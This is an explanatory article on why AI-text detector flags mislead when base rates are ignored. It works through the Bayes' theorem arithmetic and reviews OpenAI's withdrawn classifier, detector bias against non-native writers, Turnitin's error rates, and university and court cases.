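# Base-rate neglect and false positives in AI-generated text detectors

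## What a detector's flag means when most text is human-written

AI-text detectors estimate whether a language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, produced a piece of writing. Teachers run them on essays, and some journals and conferences run them on submitted papers. Discussions of their accuracy usually focus on the false-positive rate, the share of human-written texts that a detector flags as AI-written. But a teacher with a flagged essay needs to know the chance that it is AI-written, which depends on how much of the submitted writing came from AI. Base-rate neglect means judging how likely something is from the evidence at hand while ignoring how common it is. It leads people to conclude from a 5% false-positive rate that a flagged text is 95% likely to be AI-written, though the actual probability can be very different.

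### How a detector arrives at a flag

A detector gives each text a score and flags the text if the score passes a threshold. One long-standing basis for the score is perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text's words are to a language model. For a text of T tokens (words or pieces of words), *Detecting the Machine* (2026), a benchmark of detection methods, gives the formula as

PPL(x) = exp( −(1/T) · Σ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) )

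The model assigns each token a probability given the tokens before it. If every token gets a probability of one in twenty, the perplexity is 20. AI-written text was more predictable than human writing for the older GPT-2 and GPT-Neo models in the benchmark, so low perplexity counts as evidence of AI. The evidence is imperfect because people also write predictable prose, especially in technical fields or in a second language.

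Other detectors learn from examples. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, trained classifiers on 3,164 scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT, each paired with an AI rewrite. They then scored thousands of human abstracts not used in training and set the threshold at the 99th percentile of those scores. This fixed the false-positive rate on those abstracts at 1%, and the researchers still had to find out how much AI text the classifier would detect at that threshold. General-purpose models can now detect AI text without special training. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers asked such models to estimate the AI share of a document, flagged estimates of 0.5 or more, and got few false positives.

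Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Nakajima and Mizuno built a screen from 23 classifiers, each trained on a different language model's rewrites, and flagged an abstract if any of the classifiers did. The screen missed 1.4% of the rewrites by the newest model in the study but flagged 11.9% of the human abstracts. When they recalibrated it to flag about 1% of human abstracts, it missed one in six of the same model's rewrites. Users make a similar choice when they decide which labels to act on. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that the commercial detector GPTZero has a very low false-positive rate on university admissions essays from before ChatGPT when only the label "AI" counts. The rate rises about tenfold if "mixed" labels count too and the user accepts lower confidence.

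Better software eases this trade but cannot abolish it. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, imagines a perfect detector that knows exactly how probable every possible text x is under human authorship, P_H(x), and under AI authorship, P_A(x). If the two sources are equally common, the detector does best by naming whichever makes the text more probable. It still errs whenever the less probable source was the real one, and its average error is

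½ · Σ min{P_H(x), P_A(x)}

summed over all texts. The sum measures the overlap between human and AI writing. It reaches zero only if no text could come from both. A longer text may carry more evidence and so reduce the overlap, but for a given kind of text no algorithm can go below this floor.

### From error rates to the chance that a flag is right

The base rate, p, is the share of all texts in the tested group that are AI-written. Sensitivity, s, is the share of AI-written texts that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate, f, is the share of human-written texts that it flags. The teacher's figure is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged texts that are AI-written. Sensitivity and the false-positive rate describe how often the detector flags texts whose authorship is already known, while the PPV describes how likely a text is to be AI-written once it has been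 flagged.

Suppose a school tests N texts. Of these, p·N are AI-written, and the detector flags s·p·N of them. The other (1−p)·N are human-written, and it flags f·(1−p)·N of those. Dividing the correct flags by all flags, N cancels:

PPV = s·p / (s·p + f·(1−p))

This is Bayes' theorem applied to a flag, and Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues (2021), in *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, give the same formula for diagnostic tests, with disease prevalence in the place of p. The relation is easier to see in odds, that is, correct flags divided by wrong ones:

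PPV / (1−PPV) = [p / (1−p)] × [s / f]

The first bracket is the odds that a text is AI-written before anyone runs the detector. The detector supplies only the second bracket, the likelihood ratio, which is the factor by which a flag multiplies those odds.

Schnell gives an example with 10,000 essays and a detector that has 95% sensitivity and a 5% false-positive rate. If 1% of the essays are AI-written, the detector flags 95 of the 100 AI essays and 495 of the 9,900 human ones. Only 95 of the 590 flags are correct, so the positive predictive value is about 16%. If half the essays are AI-written, the same detector flags 4,750 of the 5,000 AI essays and 250 of the 5,000 human ones, and the positive predictive value is 95%. The likelihood ratio is 95/5 = 19 in both cases, but it multiplies prior odds of 1 to 99 in the first and 1 to 1 in the second.

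Schnell's 5% false positive rate is an illustration, not the best current rate. When Nakajima and Mizuno ran 5,000 human-written abstracts through Pangram, a commercial detector, it flagged one.

Tversky and Kahneman, the psychologists who did most to establish base-rate neglect, used the word "neglect" for cases in which people ignore the base rate or grossly underweight it. Their best-known example is a hit-and-run accident involving a taxi at night, in a city where 85% of cabs are Green and 15% are Blue. A witness identifies the cab as Blue, and a court finds that the witness names each colour correctly 80% of the time. *Evidential Impact of Base Rates* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) multiplies the prior odds of 15/85 by the likelihood ratio of 80/20 to get odds of 12/17, or a 41% chance that the cab was Blue. The typical answer was 80%, which is just the witness's reliability. When the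 question left the witness out, almost everyone answered 15%, so people understood the base rate but dropped it once they had a specific report. The paper also cites a question that other researchers put to 60 doctors and students at Harvard Medical School, about a disease affecting 1 person in 1,000 and a test with a 5% false-positive rate. Assuming the test catches every case, a positive result means about a 2% chance of disease. Eleven of the 60 gave that answer, and almost half said 95%.

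Ignoring the base rate amounts to assuming that an essay is equally likely to be AI-generated or human-written before the detector checks it. The intuitive 95% therefore happens to be correct for Schnell's second group of essays but is badly wrong for the first.

A text detector's false-positive rate, f in the formula, can vary with the kind and length of text being tested. Monaghan and colleagues treat a medical test's error rates as stable across populations, apart from some complications they set aside, but this is a poor assumption for text detectors. In *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (2026), researchers set thresholds for eight detectors so that each flagged at most 5% of the human texts in one collection. On a different benchmark, the same thresholds flagged between 3.87% and 30.20% of human texts, depending on the detector. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) reports that a threshold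 meant to give a 5% false-positive rate on 200-token passages gave 29% on 10-token passages for a detector called Binoculars, and 1% for a simpler one. The formula therefore needs the false-positive rate for texts like the one under suspicion, and a vendor's average over other material may be too high or too low.

The base rate, p, depends on what counts as AI-written and which essays are tested. Schnell describes one writer who asks a model only to correct grammar, another who takes an outline from it and writes every sentence, and another who rebuilds a machine draft paragraph by paragraph. The school or journal must decide whether these essays count as AI-written, and its decision changes p. The decision also changes s, because a detector trained on wholly machine-written text may well miss an essay whose outline alone came from a model. A teacher who scans only essays that already look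 suspicious will face a higher base rate than one who scans the whole class, if the suspicions have any merit.

### Innocent writers and wrong flags

People who argue about detectors often confuse the number of innocent writers flagged with the share of flags that are wrong. The first is the number of human-written texts times the false positive rate f, so it doesn't depend on the detector's sensitivity s. The second is 1 − PPV, which depends on f, s and the proportion of texts that are AI-generated, p.

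Half of all flags are wrong when the correct ones equal the wrong ones:

s·p = f·(1−p), and so p = f / (f + s)

This break-even base rate is 5% for Schnell's detector. It is 1/81, or about 1.2%, for a detector with an assumed sensitivity of 80% and f = 1%, which is roughly what Turnitin has claimed for its product. When the base rate is below break-even, most flags are wrong. The table applies the 1% and 80% figures to 10,000 texts.

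| Base rate | Human-written texts flagged | AI-written texts flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 80 | 55% |
| 5% | 95 | 400 | 19% |
| 20% | 80 | 1,600 | 5% |
| 50% | 50 | 4,000 | 1% |

Between the first row and the third, the number of innocent writers flagged falls only from 99 to 80, while the share of flags that are wrong drops from over half to one in twenty. A university that tests 100,000 essays at a 20% base rate would flag 800 that students wrote unaided, though about 95% of its flags would be correct. A student advocate could cite the 800 and an administrator the 95%, and neither figure would refute the other. The number of innocent writers flagged matters when deciding whether to use the screen at all and how to treat the people it flags, while the share of wrong flags determines how far to believe any one flag.

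A 1% false-positive rate means most flags are wrong only if AI writing is rare in the group being tested, and anyone who says most flags are wrong needs evidence of that rarity. But a low false-positive rate does not make a flag reliable in a group where hardly anyone uses AI, such as a class that writes by hand under supervision and then types up the results.

### What "98% AI" can mean

So far a flag has been a yes or no, but many detectors show a percentage instead. A score of "98% AI-generated" often doesn't mean a 98% probability that AI wrote the essay, though a teacher will naturally read it that way.

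Some detectors' percentages measure a share of the text. Turnitin's *How should I review the AI Writing report?* defines its figure as the amount of qualifying text that likely came from a language model, and Turnitin's *AI writing detection in the classic report view* warns that this need not be a percentage of the entire submission. Pangram's *What does your AI detection score mean?* (2026) explains that the software scores a document in segments, so 30% on a ten-page paper means roughly three pages with the patterns of AI writing. Turning such a share into a verdict requires a further rule. *IdeaLens* (2026), for example, counted a text as AI when Pangram's AI fraction plus half its "AI-assisted" fraction was at least 0.5.

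GPTZero's percentage instead expresses the model's confidence in its classification of the whole document. The company's help page, updated in October 2026, notes that "100% AI" does not mean that AI wrote 100% of the sentences. Taken literally as a probability, 100% would be an extraordinary claim because, by Schnell's reasoning, it would require that no human could have produced those words. Some scores are neither shares of the text nor probabilities. The benchmark *Detecting the Machine* converts raw perplexity to a scale from 0 to 1, in one version by rank. On the ranked scale, 0.98 means only that the text is more predictable than nearly everything else in the collection.

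A company can try to calibrate its detector so that the scores work as probabilities. Ideally, as Adam explains in *How the Best AI Detector Provides Interpretable Scores*, a post for GPTZero, the detector should be right about 79% of the documents that score 79%. GPTZero adjusts its scores toward this goal, and it tuned its confidence labels on an internal dataset. But a calibrated score depends on the base rate in the texts used to calibrate it. Schnell points out that a detector calibrated on equal numbers of human and AI texts may not give correct probabilities in a classroom with a different mix.

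The error can be calculated if the classroom's human and AI texts otherwise resemble those in the collection. On a half-and-half collection, the starting odds are even, so a score of 98% means the evidence in the text alone gives odds of 49 to 1 that it is AI-written. If 10% of the classroom's essays are AI-written, the starting odds are 1 to 9, and the same score means a probability of about 84%. If 1% are AI-written, the probability is 33%. If 80% are, the displayed 98% is slightly too low.

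## OpenAI's withdrawn classifier and the Stanford study of non-native writers, 2023

On 31 January 2023, two months after ChatGPT appeared, OpenAI released a public detector for text from its own and other organisations' language models. OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) reports that, on a "challenge set" of English texts, the classifier labelled 26% of the AI-written texts and 9% of the human-written ones "likely AI-written". The post does not describe the texts in this set. The name suggests hard cases, so the figures may not hold for ordinary homework, and they do not measure the detectors of 2026.

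OpenAI built the classifier by training a language model on pairs of texts about the same topic, one by a person and one by a machine. The human texts came from sources such as the data behind its earlier models and answers people wrote to prompts for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI split each text into a prompt and a response, then generated responses to the same prompts with various models. For the public version, it set the threshold to keep false positives low, so the classifier applied the label only when its confidence was high. That choice helps explain why it caught only 26% of the AI texts, but it still flagged 9% of the human ones. Its likelihood ratio was therefore 26/9, or about 2.9, compared with 19 for Schnell's imaginary detector.

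OpenAI warned users not to treat the classifier as "a primary decision-making tool". It was very unreliable on texts under 1,000 characters and much worse in languages other than English. It could not judge highly predictable text, such as a list of the first 1,000 prime numbers, which is the same whoever writes it. People could edit AI text to evade detection. On texts very unlike its training data, the classifier sometimes gave wrong results with extremely high confidence. None of these warnings concerned how common AI writing was among the texts a teacher might check.

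### What a flag from the classifier was worth

Six weeks later, Tarran (2023), in *OpenAI's text classifier won't calm fears about AI-written homework*, put OpenAI's two rates into Bayes' theorem. He took his base rates from student surveys. In a poll by *The Stanford Daily*, about 5% of respondents had submitted ChatGPT's text with little or no editing, and 17% had used ChatGPT for final assignments or exams. Another survey, by Intelligent.com, found that 30% of college students had used it for written homework. His results for 1,000 pieces of homework follow.

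| Base rate | AI-written texts flagged | Human-written texts flagged | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13 | 86 | 13% |
| 17% | 44 | 75 | 37% |
| 30% | 78 | 63 | 55% |

In the first row, a flag raises the chance that a text was written by AI from 5% to 13%, so about seven in eight flags are wrong. The absence of a flag lowers the chance only from 5% to about 4%. Correct flags outnumber wrong ones once the base rate exceeds 9/35, or about 26%.

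The surveys counted students who used ChatGPT, but the formula requires the share of texts written with it. A student who used ChatGPT for one essay in a term counts in full towards the 30%, even if they wrote the rest unaided. The true base rates could therefore have been lower than Tarran's, unless enough students hid their use from the pollsters to offset this. His article also quotes the statistician Robert Matthews, who objected to judging an individual student by a group's average at all.

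Tarran then calculated how much of the homework would have to be AI-written for a flag to be reliable enough, using legal standards of proof as a guide. Civil courts generally require a probability above 50%, and judges in surveys have put "beyond reasonable doubt" somewhere between 80% and 99%. For a flag from OpenAI's classifier to be right 80% of the time, at least 58% of the homework would have to be AI-written. For 90%, the figure is 76%. In either case, even before running the classifier, a teacher would have reason to think an essay was more likely AI-written than not.

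### A test without false accusations, and the withdrawal

Weber-Wulff, Anohina-Naumeca and colleagues (2023) got a much better result on human writing when they tested the classifier in March 2023. For *Testing of Detection Tools for AI-Generated Text*, they ran 14 detectors on 54 documents of known origin, 18 of them written by humans. Nine researchers each wrote one text in English and one in another language, and DeepL or Google Translate translated the second into English. They kept all these texts off the internet before the test so that no language model could have trained on them. OpenAI's classifier labeled none of the 18 "likely" or "possibly" AI-generated.

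The classifier missed 16 of the 36 ChatGPT documents, including seven of the nine that a paraphrasing tool had reworded. It gave 12 of the 36 the label "likely", the only label OpenAI counted in its 26% detection rate. *AI for scientific integrity*, a 2025 review, describes another 2023 test, in which the classifier missed an average of 49% of ChatGPT's answers to questions from 32 university courses.

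The classifier flagged none of the 18 human texts, but that sample is too small to overturn OpenAI's 9% false-positive rate. If the true rate were 9%, all 18 texts would still pass about 18% of the time. At the usual 95% confidence level, the result rules out only rates above about 15%. The texts were also long, at around 10,000 characters each, and OpenAI had reported that the classifier usually improved with length. A false-positive rate of zero would make the positive predictive value 100% at any base rate, but 18 texts are not enough to establish that.

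OpenAI withdrew the classifier on 20 July 2023 because of "its low rate of accuracy", according to a note it added to the original post. The note does not mention base rates, although accuracy in the usual sense, the share of all texts that a detector classifies correctly, depends on them. If every unflagged text is counted as human, OpenAI's published rates give an accuracy of 58.5% on an even mix of human and AI texts, and about 88% where only 5% are AI-written. A detector that never flagged anything would score 95% on the second mix. The withdrawal is good evidence that the classifier was weak, but it does not show what share of its flags were wrong in any particular school.

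OpenAI has not released a successor. Entrepreneur reported that later in 2023 the company's guide for teachers answered the question of whether detectors work with "In short, no". OpenAI's current advice, *How can educators respond to students presenting AI-generated content as their own?*, softens this to "not in our experience". It adds that a detector OpenAI tried to train labelled Shakespeare and the Declaration of Independence as AI-generated. There were also signs that the detector could disproportionately affect students who had learned English as a second language.

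The company has instead worked on marking text at the source. An August 2024 update to OpenAI's *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024) describes a text watermark that a matching tool could later recognise. OpenAI called it highly accurate but easy to defeat by translating the text or rewording it with another model. It also worried that a watermark could stigmatise non-native English speakers who use AI as a writing aid. A spokesperson told SiliconANGLE (2024) that the method was "technically promising" but had "important risks". In the update, OpenAI also warns that even a low false-positive rate produces many false positives when the volume of text is large, which concerns the number of innocent writers flagged rather than the share of flags that are wrong.

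On 5 October 2026, OpenAI added a notice to *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) saying that it was extending its provenance work from images and audio to text in the EU to comply with the AI Act. Provenance marks can identify the output of OpenAI's own models, whereas the 2023 classifier was meant to judge text from any source.

### Non-native writers and the seven detectors

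A single false-positive rate can also hide large differences between groups of writers. In March 2023, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues at Stanford University tested seven widely used detectors, including GPTZero, ZeroGPT and Originality.AI, on essays that predate ChatGPT. The OpenAI tool they tested was an older detector for text from GPT-2, a 2019 model, not the classifier released in January 2023. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023) reports results for 91 practice essays for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, taken from a Chinese educational forum, and 88 essays by US eighth-graders, aged about 13 or 14. The average false-positive rate was 61.2% on the TOEFL essays and 5.2% on the American ones.

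Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector, so a teacher who kept trying detectors until one flagged the essay would have accused almost everyone. Requiring all seven detectors to agree would not have solved the problem, because they all flagged the same 18 essays. If their errors had been independent, with an average rate of 61.2%, they would have been expected to agree in flagging at most three essays. Because their errors overlapped, a second or third flag added less evidence than it seemed to.

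Liang and colleagues traced the shared mistakes to detectors treating low perplexity as a sign of AI. People writing in a second language tend to use a narrower vocabulary and simpler sentences, which lowers perplexity by making each next word easier to predict. The 18 essays that all seven detectors flagged had significantly lower perplexity than the others. The researchers also examined 1,574 papers accepted by ICLR 2023, a machine-learning conference whose submissions closed before ChatGPT's release. Abstracts by authors based in non-native English-speaking countries had lower perplexity, even after the researchers adjusted for the papers' review ratings.

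Two experiments tested the explanation by changing the essays' vocabulary. In one, the researchers asked ChatGPT to make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's. Perplexity rose, the average share of essays flagged fell from 61.2% to 11.8%, and only one essay was still flagged by all seven detectors. In the other, they asked ChatGPT to simplify the word choices in the American essays as if a non-native speaker had written them. Perplexity fell, and the share flagged rose from 5.2% to 56.7%.

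The experiment on the TOEFL essays is the stronger evidence. ChatGPT helped rewrite both sets of essays, so some of the extra flags on the American ones could reflect real traces of AI rather than plain vocabulary. Such traces should also have raised the share of TOEFL essays flagged, but that share fell after the rewrite.

### What the gap does to a flag

The paper's main comparison covers only human-written essays, so calculating a positive predictive value requires two assumptions. The table assumes that, in each group, 10% of essays are AI-written and the detectors flag 90% of those. It applies the two false-positive rates to 1,000 essays from each group and to a mixed school.

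| 1,000 essays from | AI-written texts flagged | Human-written texts flagged | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers like the US pupils | 90 | 47 | 66% |
| Writers like the TOEFL candidates | 90 | 551 | 14% |
| A school with 900 of the US kind and 100 of the TOEFL kind | 90 | 97 | 48% |

The mixed school would measure an overall false-positive rate of about 11% and conclude that a flag is right about half the time. That estimate would be too low for flags against native speakers and far too high for flags against non-native speakers. About 55 of the 97 innocent writers flagged would be non-native speakers, though they wrote only a tenth of the essays.

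The base rate of AI use among the TOEFL writers would have to reach about 57% before a flag against one of them was as likely to be correct as a flag against a US pupil at a base rate of 10%. Non-native speakers may have more reason to use AI, which would raise their base rate, but with a 90% sensitivity and a 61.2% false-positive rate, a flag multiplies the odds that an essay is AI-written by only about 1.5.

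### Later evidence on the gap

Liang and colleagues called their work a pilot study. Chance cannot plausibly explain a gap between 61% and 5%, even with only about 90 essays in each group. But essays from one Chinese forum may not represent non-native writers in general, and the two groups differed in age and task as well as in first language. Most of the detectors also relied on GPT-2, and the researchers did not settle whether the bias would persist with newer models.

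Turnitin, whose detector was not among the seven, objected that all the TOEFL essays were under 150 words, too short for its software to accept. The company ran its own test on shorter and longer human-written texts by native and non-native writers, with up to 2,000 texts in each of the four groups. On texts of at least 300 words, false-positive rates were slightly above its 1% target, and the small gap between native and non-native writers was not statistically significant. On texts of 150 to 300 words, the gap was larger and the rates were significantly above the target. Length may therefore explain part of the 61.2% false-positive rate, but probably not all of it, because flags fell sharply when the researchers asked ChatGPT to change the essays' wording, not to lengthen them.

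Detectors designed for a particular test have avoided the problem. *Effects of Generation Model on Detecting AI-generated Essays in a Writing Test* (Zu, Fauss and Li, 2025) summarises a 2024 study by Jiang and colleagues of the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school. Jiang's team trained detectors on 10,000 essays by real candidates and 10,000 by ChatGPT, all answering the same 50 writing tasks. The best detector was nearly 100% accurate on essays held back from training and showed no evidence of bias against non-native speakers. It used perplexity, measured by GPT-2, which Liang and colleagues had blamed for the bias they found, but combined it with measures of grammar, vocabulary and organisation. It was also trained on essays by the kind of candidates it would be used to assess. Schnell argues that Liang's and Jiang's findings need not conflict, since they concern different detectors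 and different populations.

Zu and colleagues got similarly low false-positive rates on an English proficiency test that asked for only 100 words or more. Their best detector flagged one of 1,000 human essays, so short answers need not produce many false positives if a detector has trained on answers to the same questions. But one detector trained only on essays from GPT-3.5 missed 522 of 1,000 essays from GPT-4, and it flagged 22 of the 1,000 human essays. Few teachers could collect thousands of essays known to be human-written for each assignment, let alone repeat the work for every new model.

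Evidence on general-purpose detectors is mixed. In *The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools*, Pratama (2025) tested GPTZero, ZeroGPT and DetectGPT on 72 journal abstracts, half by authors based in countries where English is not widely spoken. He reported trade-offs between accuracy and bias that disproportionately affected non-native speakers, but each group had only 36 abstracts. The 2026 study of university admissions essays found no such gap.

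For a much larger study, *Style as a Confound* (August 2026), Park, Jeong and Kim obtained 135,389 documents from a professional editing service, each in the non-native author's original version and in a version corrected by a native-speaking editor. On the originals from 2018 to 2022, which they treated as human-written, the false-positive rates of 13 publicly available detectors ranged from under 1% to 100%. Binoculars, which compares the predictions of two language models, flagged almost none. Fast-DetectGPT flagged 25%, and four detectors that use simple statistics of word predictability flagged at least 99.8%.

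The rates near 100% may reflect only a badly placed threshold, because Park and colleagues converted every detector's score to a scale from 0 to 1 and flagged anything above 0.5, without adjusting the threshold for each detector. The study also had no comparison group of native writers and tested no commercial detectors, so it does not show whether non-native writers fare worse than native ones or how they would fare with a product such as Turnitin's.

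If non-native wording triggered the flags, a native speaker's corrections should reduce them. The corrections did lower the flag rate for one detector, MAGE, from 16.7% to 7.6%, but they raised it for Fast-DetectGPT from 25.2% to 31.6%, perhaps because removing odd phrasing also makes the text more predictable.

Park and colleagues also tested OpenAI's old GPT-2 detector, which flagged 93% of the original manuscripts. Weber-Wulff and colleagues ran the online version on their nine English texts, written mostly by researchers at universities outside the English-speaking world, and it flagged none of them.

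## How universities and a court weighed detector flags, 2023 to 2026

Turnitin added an AI detector to its plagiarism checker in April 2023. Vanderbilt University (2023) said it had less than 24 hours' notice and at first could not turn the feature off. Instructors now had flags on real coursework, along with Turnitin's claim of a false-positive rate below 1% to help judge them.

Around the launch, Turnitin's chief product officer, Annie Chechitelli, wrote in *Understanding false positives within our AI writing detection capabilities* that "if we say there's AI writing, we're very sure there is". That is a claim about positive predictive value (PPV), but she supported it only with the false-positive rate.

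Turnitin's claimed 1% false-positive rate is the share of entirely human-written documents that its detector scores as more than 20% AI-written. Turnitin (2023) checked the rate on 800,000 academic papers written before ChatGPT's release. The company also found that scores below 20% were wrong more often, but Higher Ed Dive noted that it did not disclose how often. It began marking those scores with an asterisk and now hides the percentage. Turnitin accepts missing some AI text to keep false positives low, and estimates that a paper scored at 50% could be as much as 65% AI-written.

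In May 2023 Turnitin added a "sentence-level false positive rate" of about 4%, defined as the chance that a highlighted sentence is human-written. Chechitelli used the same definition in *Understanding the false positive rate for sentences*. But this is the share of highlights that are wrong, or 1 − PPV, and it depends on how much AI writing the tested documents contain. If nobody in a class used AI, every highlight would be wrong and the figure would be 100%. Turnitin found that 54% of the wrongly highlighted sentences were right next to AI writing and 10% were nowhere near any, so most came from documents that contained some.

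The educator Derek Bruff raised an early objection in *The Paradox of the False Positive*, a newsletter he wrote shortly before the launch. He imagined an instructor with 300 assignments, all by students who had not used AI. At a 1% false positive rate, the detector would wrongly flag about three, and the instructor would have no obvious way to confirm or dismiss the flags. Bruff attributed the problem to the ratio of students who avoid AI to students who use it, and said he did not know that ratio.

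### Two universities multiply by 1%

Vanderbilt disabled Turnitin's AI detector in August 2023. It had submitted 75,000 papers to Turnitin in 2022, and calculated that a 1% false-positive rate would have wrongly flagged about 750 of them. The calculation counted every paper as human-written, which was nearly true in 2022 because ChatGPT appeared only at the end of November, but was less accurate for papers written after that. Vanderbilt also disabled the detector because Turnitin had not explained in detail how it worked, there was evidence of bias against non-native writers, and the university expected detection to get harder as AI improved.

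Washington State University (WSU) made the same calculation in February 2026, when it cancelled its contract for the detector. In a memo to instructors, *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors*, Davis (2026) applied a 1% false-positive rate to the 148,547 assessments that the university ran through Turnitin in autumn 2024, which gave about 1,485 wrong flags. By then students had had ChatGPT for nearly two years. If they had used AI to write 20% of the assessments, there would still be 1,188 wrong flags. Davis gave no count of correct flags, so the estimate does not show what share of all flags were wrong.

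Davis also reported that 33% of the hearing board's AI cases between 2023 and 2025 ended in a finding of "not responsible" because the detector's output was the only evidence. WSU did not accept a detector's output as sufficient proof, so the board had to clear those students whether or not they had used AI, which means this figure is not an error rate either.

In the WSU Faculty Senate forum post *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use*, some instructors objected to the cancellation. They argued that the memo blamed the software for a use the university already prohibited. Some treated a flag as a prompt to compare an essay with the student's earlier writing, and asked what would replace the detector in writing-heavy online courses. Davis responded that most similar universities did not use detectors and that the student complaints were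 concerning.

Davis also warned in the memo that even expert human readers can have false-positive rates of 4% or more. By his calculation, readers with a 4% rate would wrongly suspect about 5,900 of the same 148,547 assessments. Cancelling the software therefore reduces false accusations only if instructors do not replace it with judgments that are wrong more often.

### A ceiling on the share of wrong flags

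A university can limit how large the share of wrong flags could be without knowing the base rate or the sensitivity. It needs the false-positive rate, f, and the flag rate, r, which is the share of all submissions that the detector flags. If p is the base rate, human-written papers make up 1−p of the total, and wrong flags make up f·(1−p). Since 1−p cannot be more than 1,

share of flags that are wrong = f·(1−p) / r ≤ f / r

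Seven weeks after the launch, Turnitin reported that it had processed 38.5 million submissions by 14 May 2023 and that 9.6% of them scored above 20%. If the false-positive rate was 1%, up to 385,000 of the roughly 3.7 million flagged submissions, or about 10%, could have been papers that people wrote unaided.

The same figures set a minimum for how common AI writing was, which was Bruff's question. If at most 1% of submissions were wrongly flagged, at least 8.6% were correctly flagged and so contained AI writing. Turnitin pointed out that instructors had allowed or even required AI for some of these submissions, so a correct flag did not necessarily mean cheating.

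The ceiling depends on the 1% false-positive rate, which comes from Turnitin's own tests. Most of the flags could be wrong only if the true rate exceeded 4.8%, which is well above Turnitin's figure but below the rates some detectors have produced on essays by non-native writers. The worldwide average flag rate also may not apply to a particular department. At a 1% false-positive rate, up to half the flags could be wrong where the detector flags 2% of papers, and all of them could be wrong where it flags 1%. WSU could have calculated its own ceiling by dividing Davis's 1,485 by the number of papers flagged that term.

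### Forty essays by one student

A student who hands in many essays faces the risk of a wrong flag each time. With a 1% false-positive rate and 40 assignments, the chance of at least one wrong flag is

1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 33%

if the errors are independent. They are not, because detectors respond to features of style that a writer carries from one essay to the next. Suppose that 5% of students write in a way that draws a wrong flag 15% of the time, while the other 95% face a rate of about 0.26%. The average is still 1%. Over 40 essays, though, practically everyone in the small group would get a wrong flag, and on average each would get six. Only a tenth of the other students would get any. The chance for a student picked at random falls from 33% to about 15%, but the burden on the unlucky few is much heavier.

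Instructors may read such repeated flags as a habit of cheating. NPR (2025) interviewed Ailsa Ostovitz, a 17-year-old in Maryland whose teachers had accused her of using AI on three assignments in two classes that school year. She said the work was her own. A student who complained to the OIA, the ombudsman for higher education in England and Wales, said that software had also flagged an earlier essay and that the university had later accepted it as human work. According to Times Higher Education's *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative AI detection tool*, the OIA upheld the complaint because the university had not properly considered the student's evidence, including essay plans. The university then reconsidered the case and found no misconduct.

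### Newby v. Adelphi

Orion Newby, a first-year student with autism at Adelphi University in New York, submitted a history essay in November 2024 after working on it with a tutor from the university's support programme. Turnitin's AI detector gave the essay a score of 100%, and his professor gave it a zero and reported him for using AI. Newby denied using AI, and his parents ran the essay through two other detectors, ZeroGPT and Grammarly's, which put the chance of AI at 0%. Adelphi's academic integrity officer found Newby responsible, ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop and then turned down his appeal.

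On 28 January 2026, in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, a New York judge annulled the finding and ordered Adelphi to expunge it from Newby's record (Marber, 2026). Her main reason was an email the professor sent Newby the day after the finding. The professor wrote that he had expected the integrity office to reach its own decision, and he advised Newby to tell the office again that he had not used AI. Marber held that this undermined the accusation and left the finding "without valid basis and devoid of reason". She also faulted the procedure because Newby had not had an adviser of his choice, the officer had ignored the two other detectors, and the same officer had decided both the case and the appeal.

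Marber did not discuss how often Turnitin flags human-written essays or how many Adelphi students used AI. The university's code required a preponderance of the relevant information, in effect the civil standard of a probability above 50%. She could have asked whether the flag met that standard, but she did not need to because the email and the procedure were enough to decide the case. Her ruling therefore does not establish that Turnitin was wrong about the essay.

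The scores were weaker evidence than they looked, both for and against Newby. Turnitin's 100% was the share of the text it flagged as AI-generated, not its certainty that the flag was correct. Turnitin warns that results for documents of a few hundred words tend to be all or nothing because the model classifies a single segment. The two 0% results helped Newby only to the extent that those detectors usually catch AI text, and a family can choose which results to submit.

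In court papers quoted by Newsday, Adelphi called Turnitin "reliable, accurate and an important tool". It said the professor had also relied on ten years of full-time teaching, and that he thought the essay did not sound like Newby or any other student. A Turnitin spokeswoman told the newspaper that the detector is meant to be one tool among several. This is a reasonable defence of detectors in general, but in Newby's case it depends on whether the professor formed his impression independently of the score. Someone who has just seen "100%" may find that the prose sounds artificial.

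### Cases that institutions won

The University of Minnesota expelled Haishan Yang, a doctoral student, over an exam he took in August 2024, and the state's Court of Appeals upheld the decision in February 2026. Brown (2026) reports in *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal* that the hearing panel relied on the graders' judgment, irrelevant sources, missing citations and Yang's inconsistent testimony. The panel admitted an AI-probability score over Yang's objection but did not rely on detector evidence. The graders had also compared his answers with ChatGPT's and found near-identical examples and phrasing, according to *Federal Court Upholds University's Disciplinary Process in AI Misconduct Case* (2025), a summary by the law firm Liebert Cassidy Whitmore of a separate suit that Yang lost. How much such matches prove depends on their false-positive rate, meaning how often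 an honest answer to the same question would resemble ChatGPT's.

A court denied a preliminary injunction against a high school in Hingham, Massachusetts, in a case that began with a detector flag. Levenson (2024), in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, recounts that Turnitin flagged parts of a history project by two pupils. Their teacher then checked the document's revision history, which showed that one pupil had spent about 52 minutes in the document, compared with seven to nine hours for other students, and that large portions had been pasted in. The footnotes cited books that do not exist, including one by "Jane Doe". These findings were much stronger evidence of AI use than the flag, because none of them depended on whether the prose was predictable.

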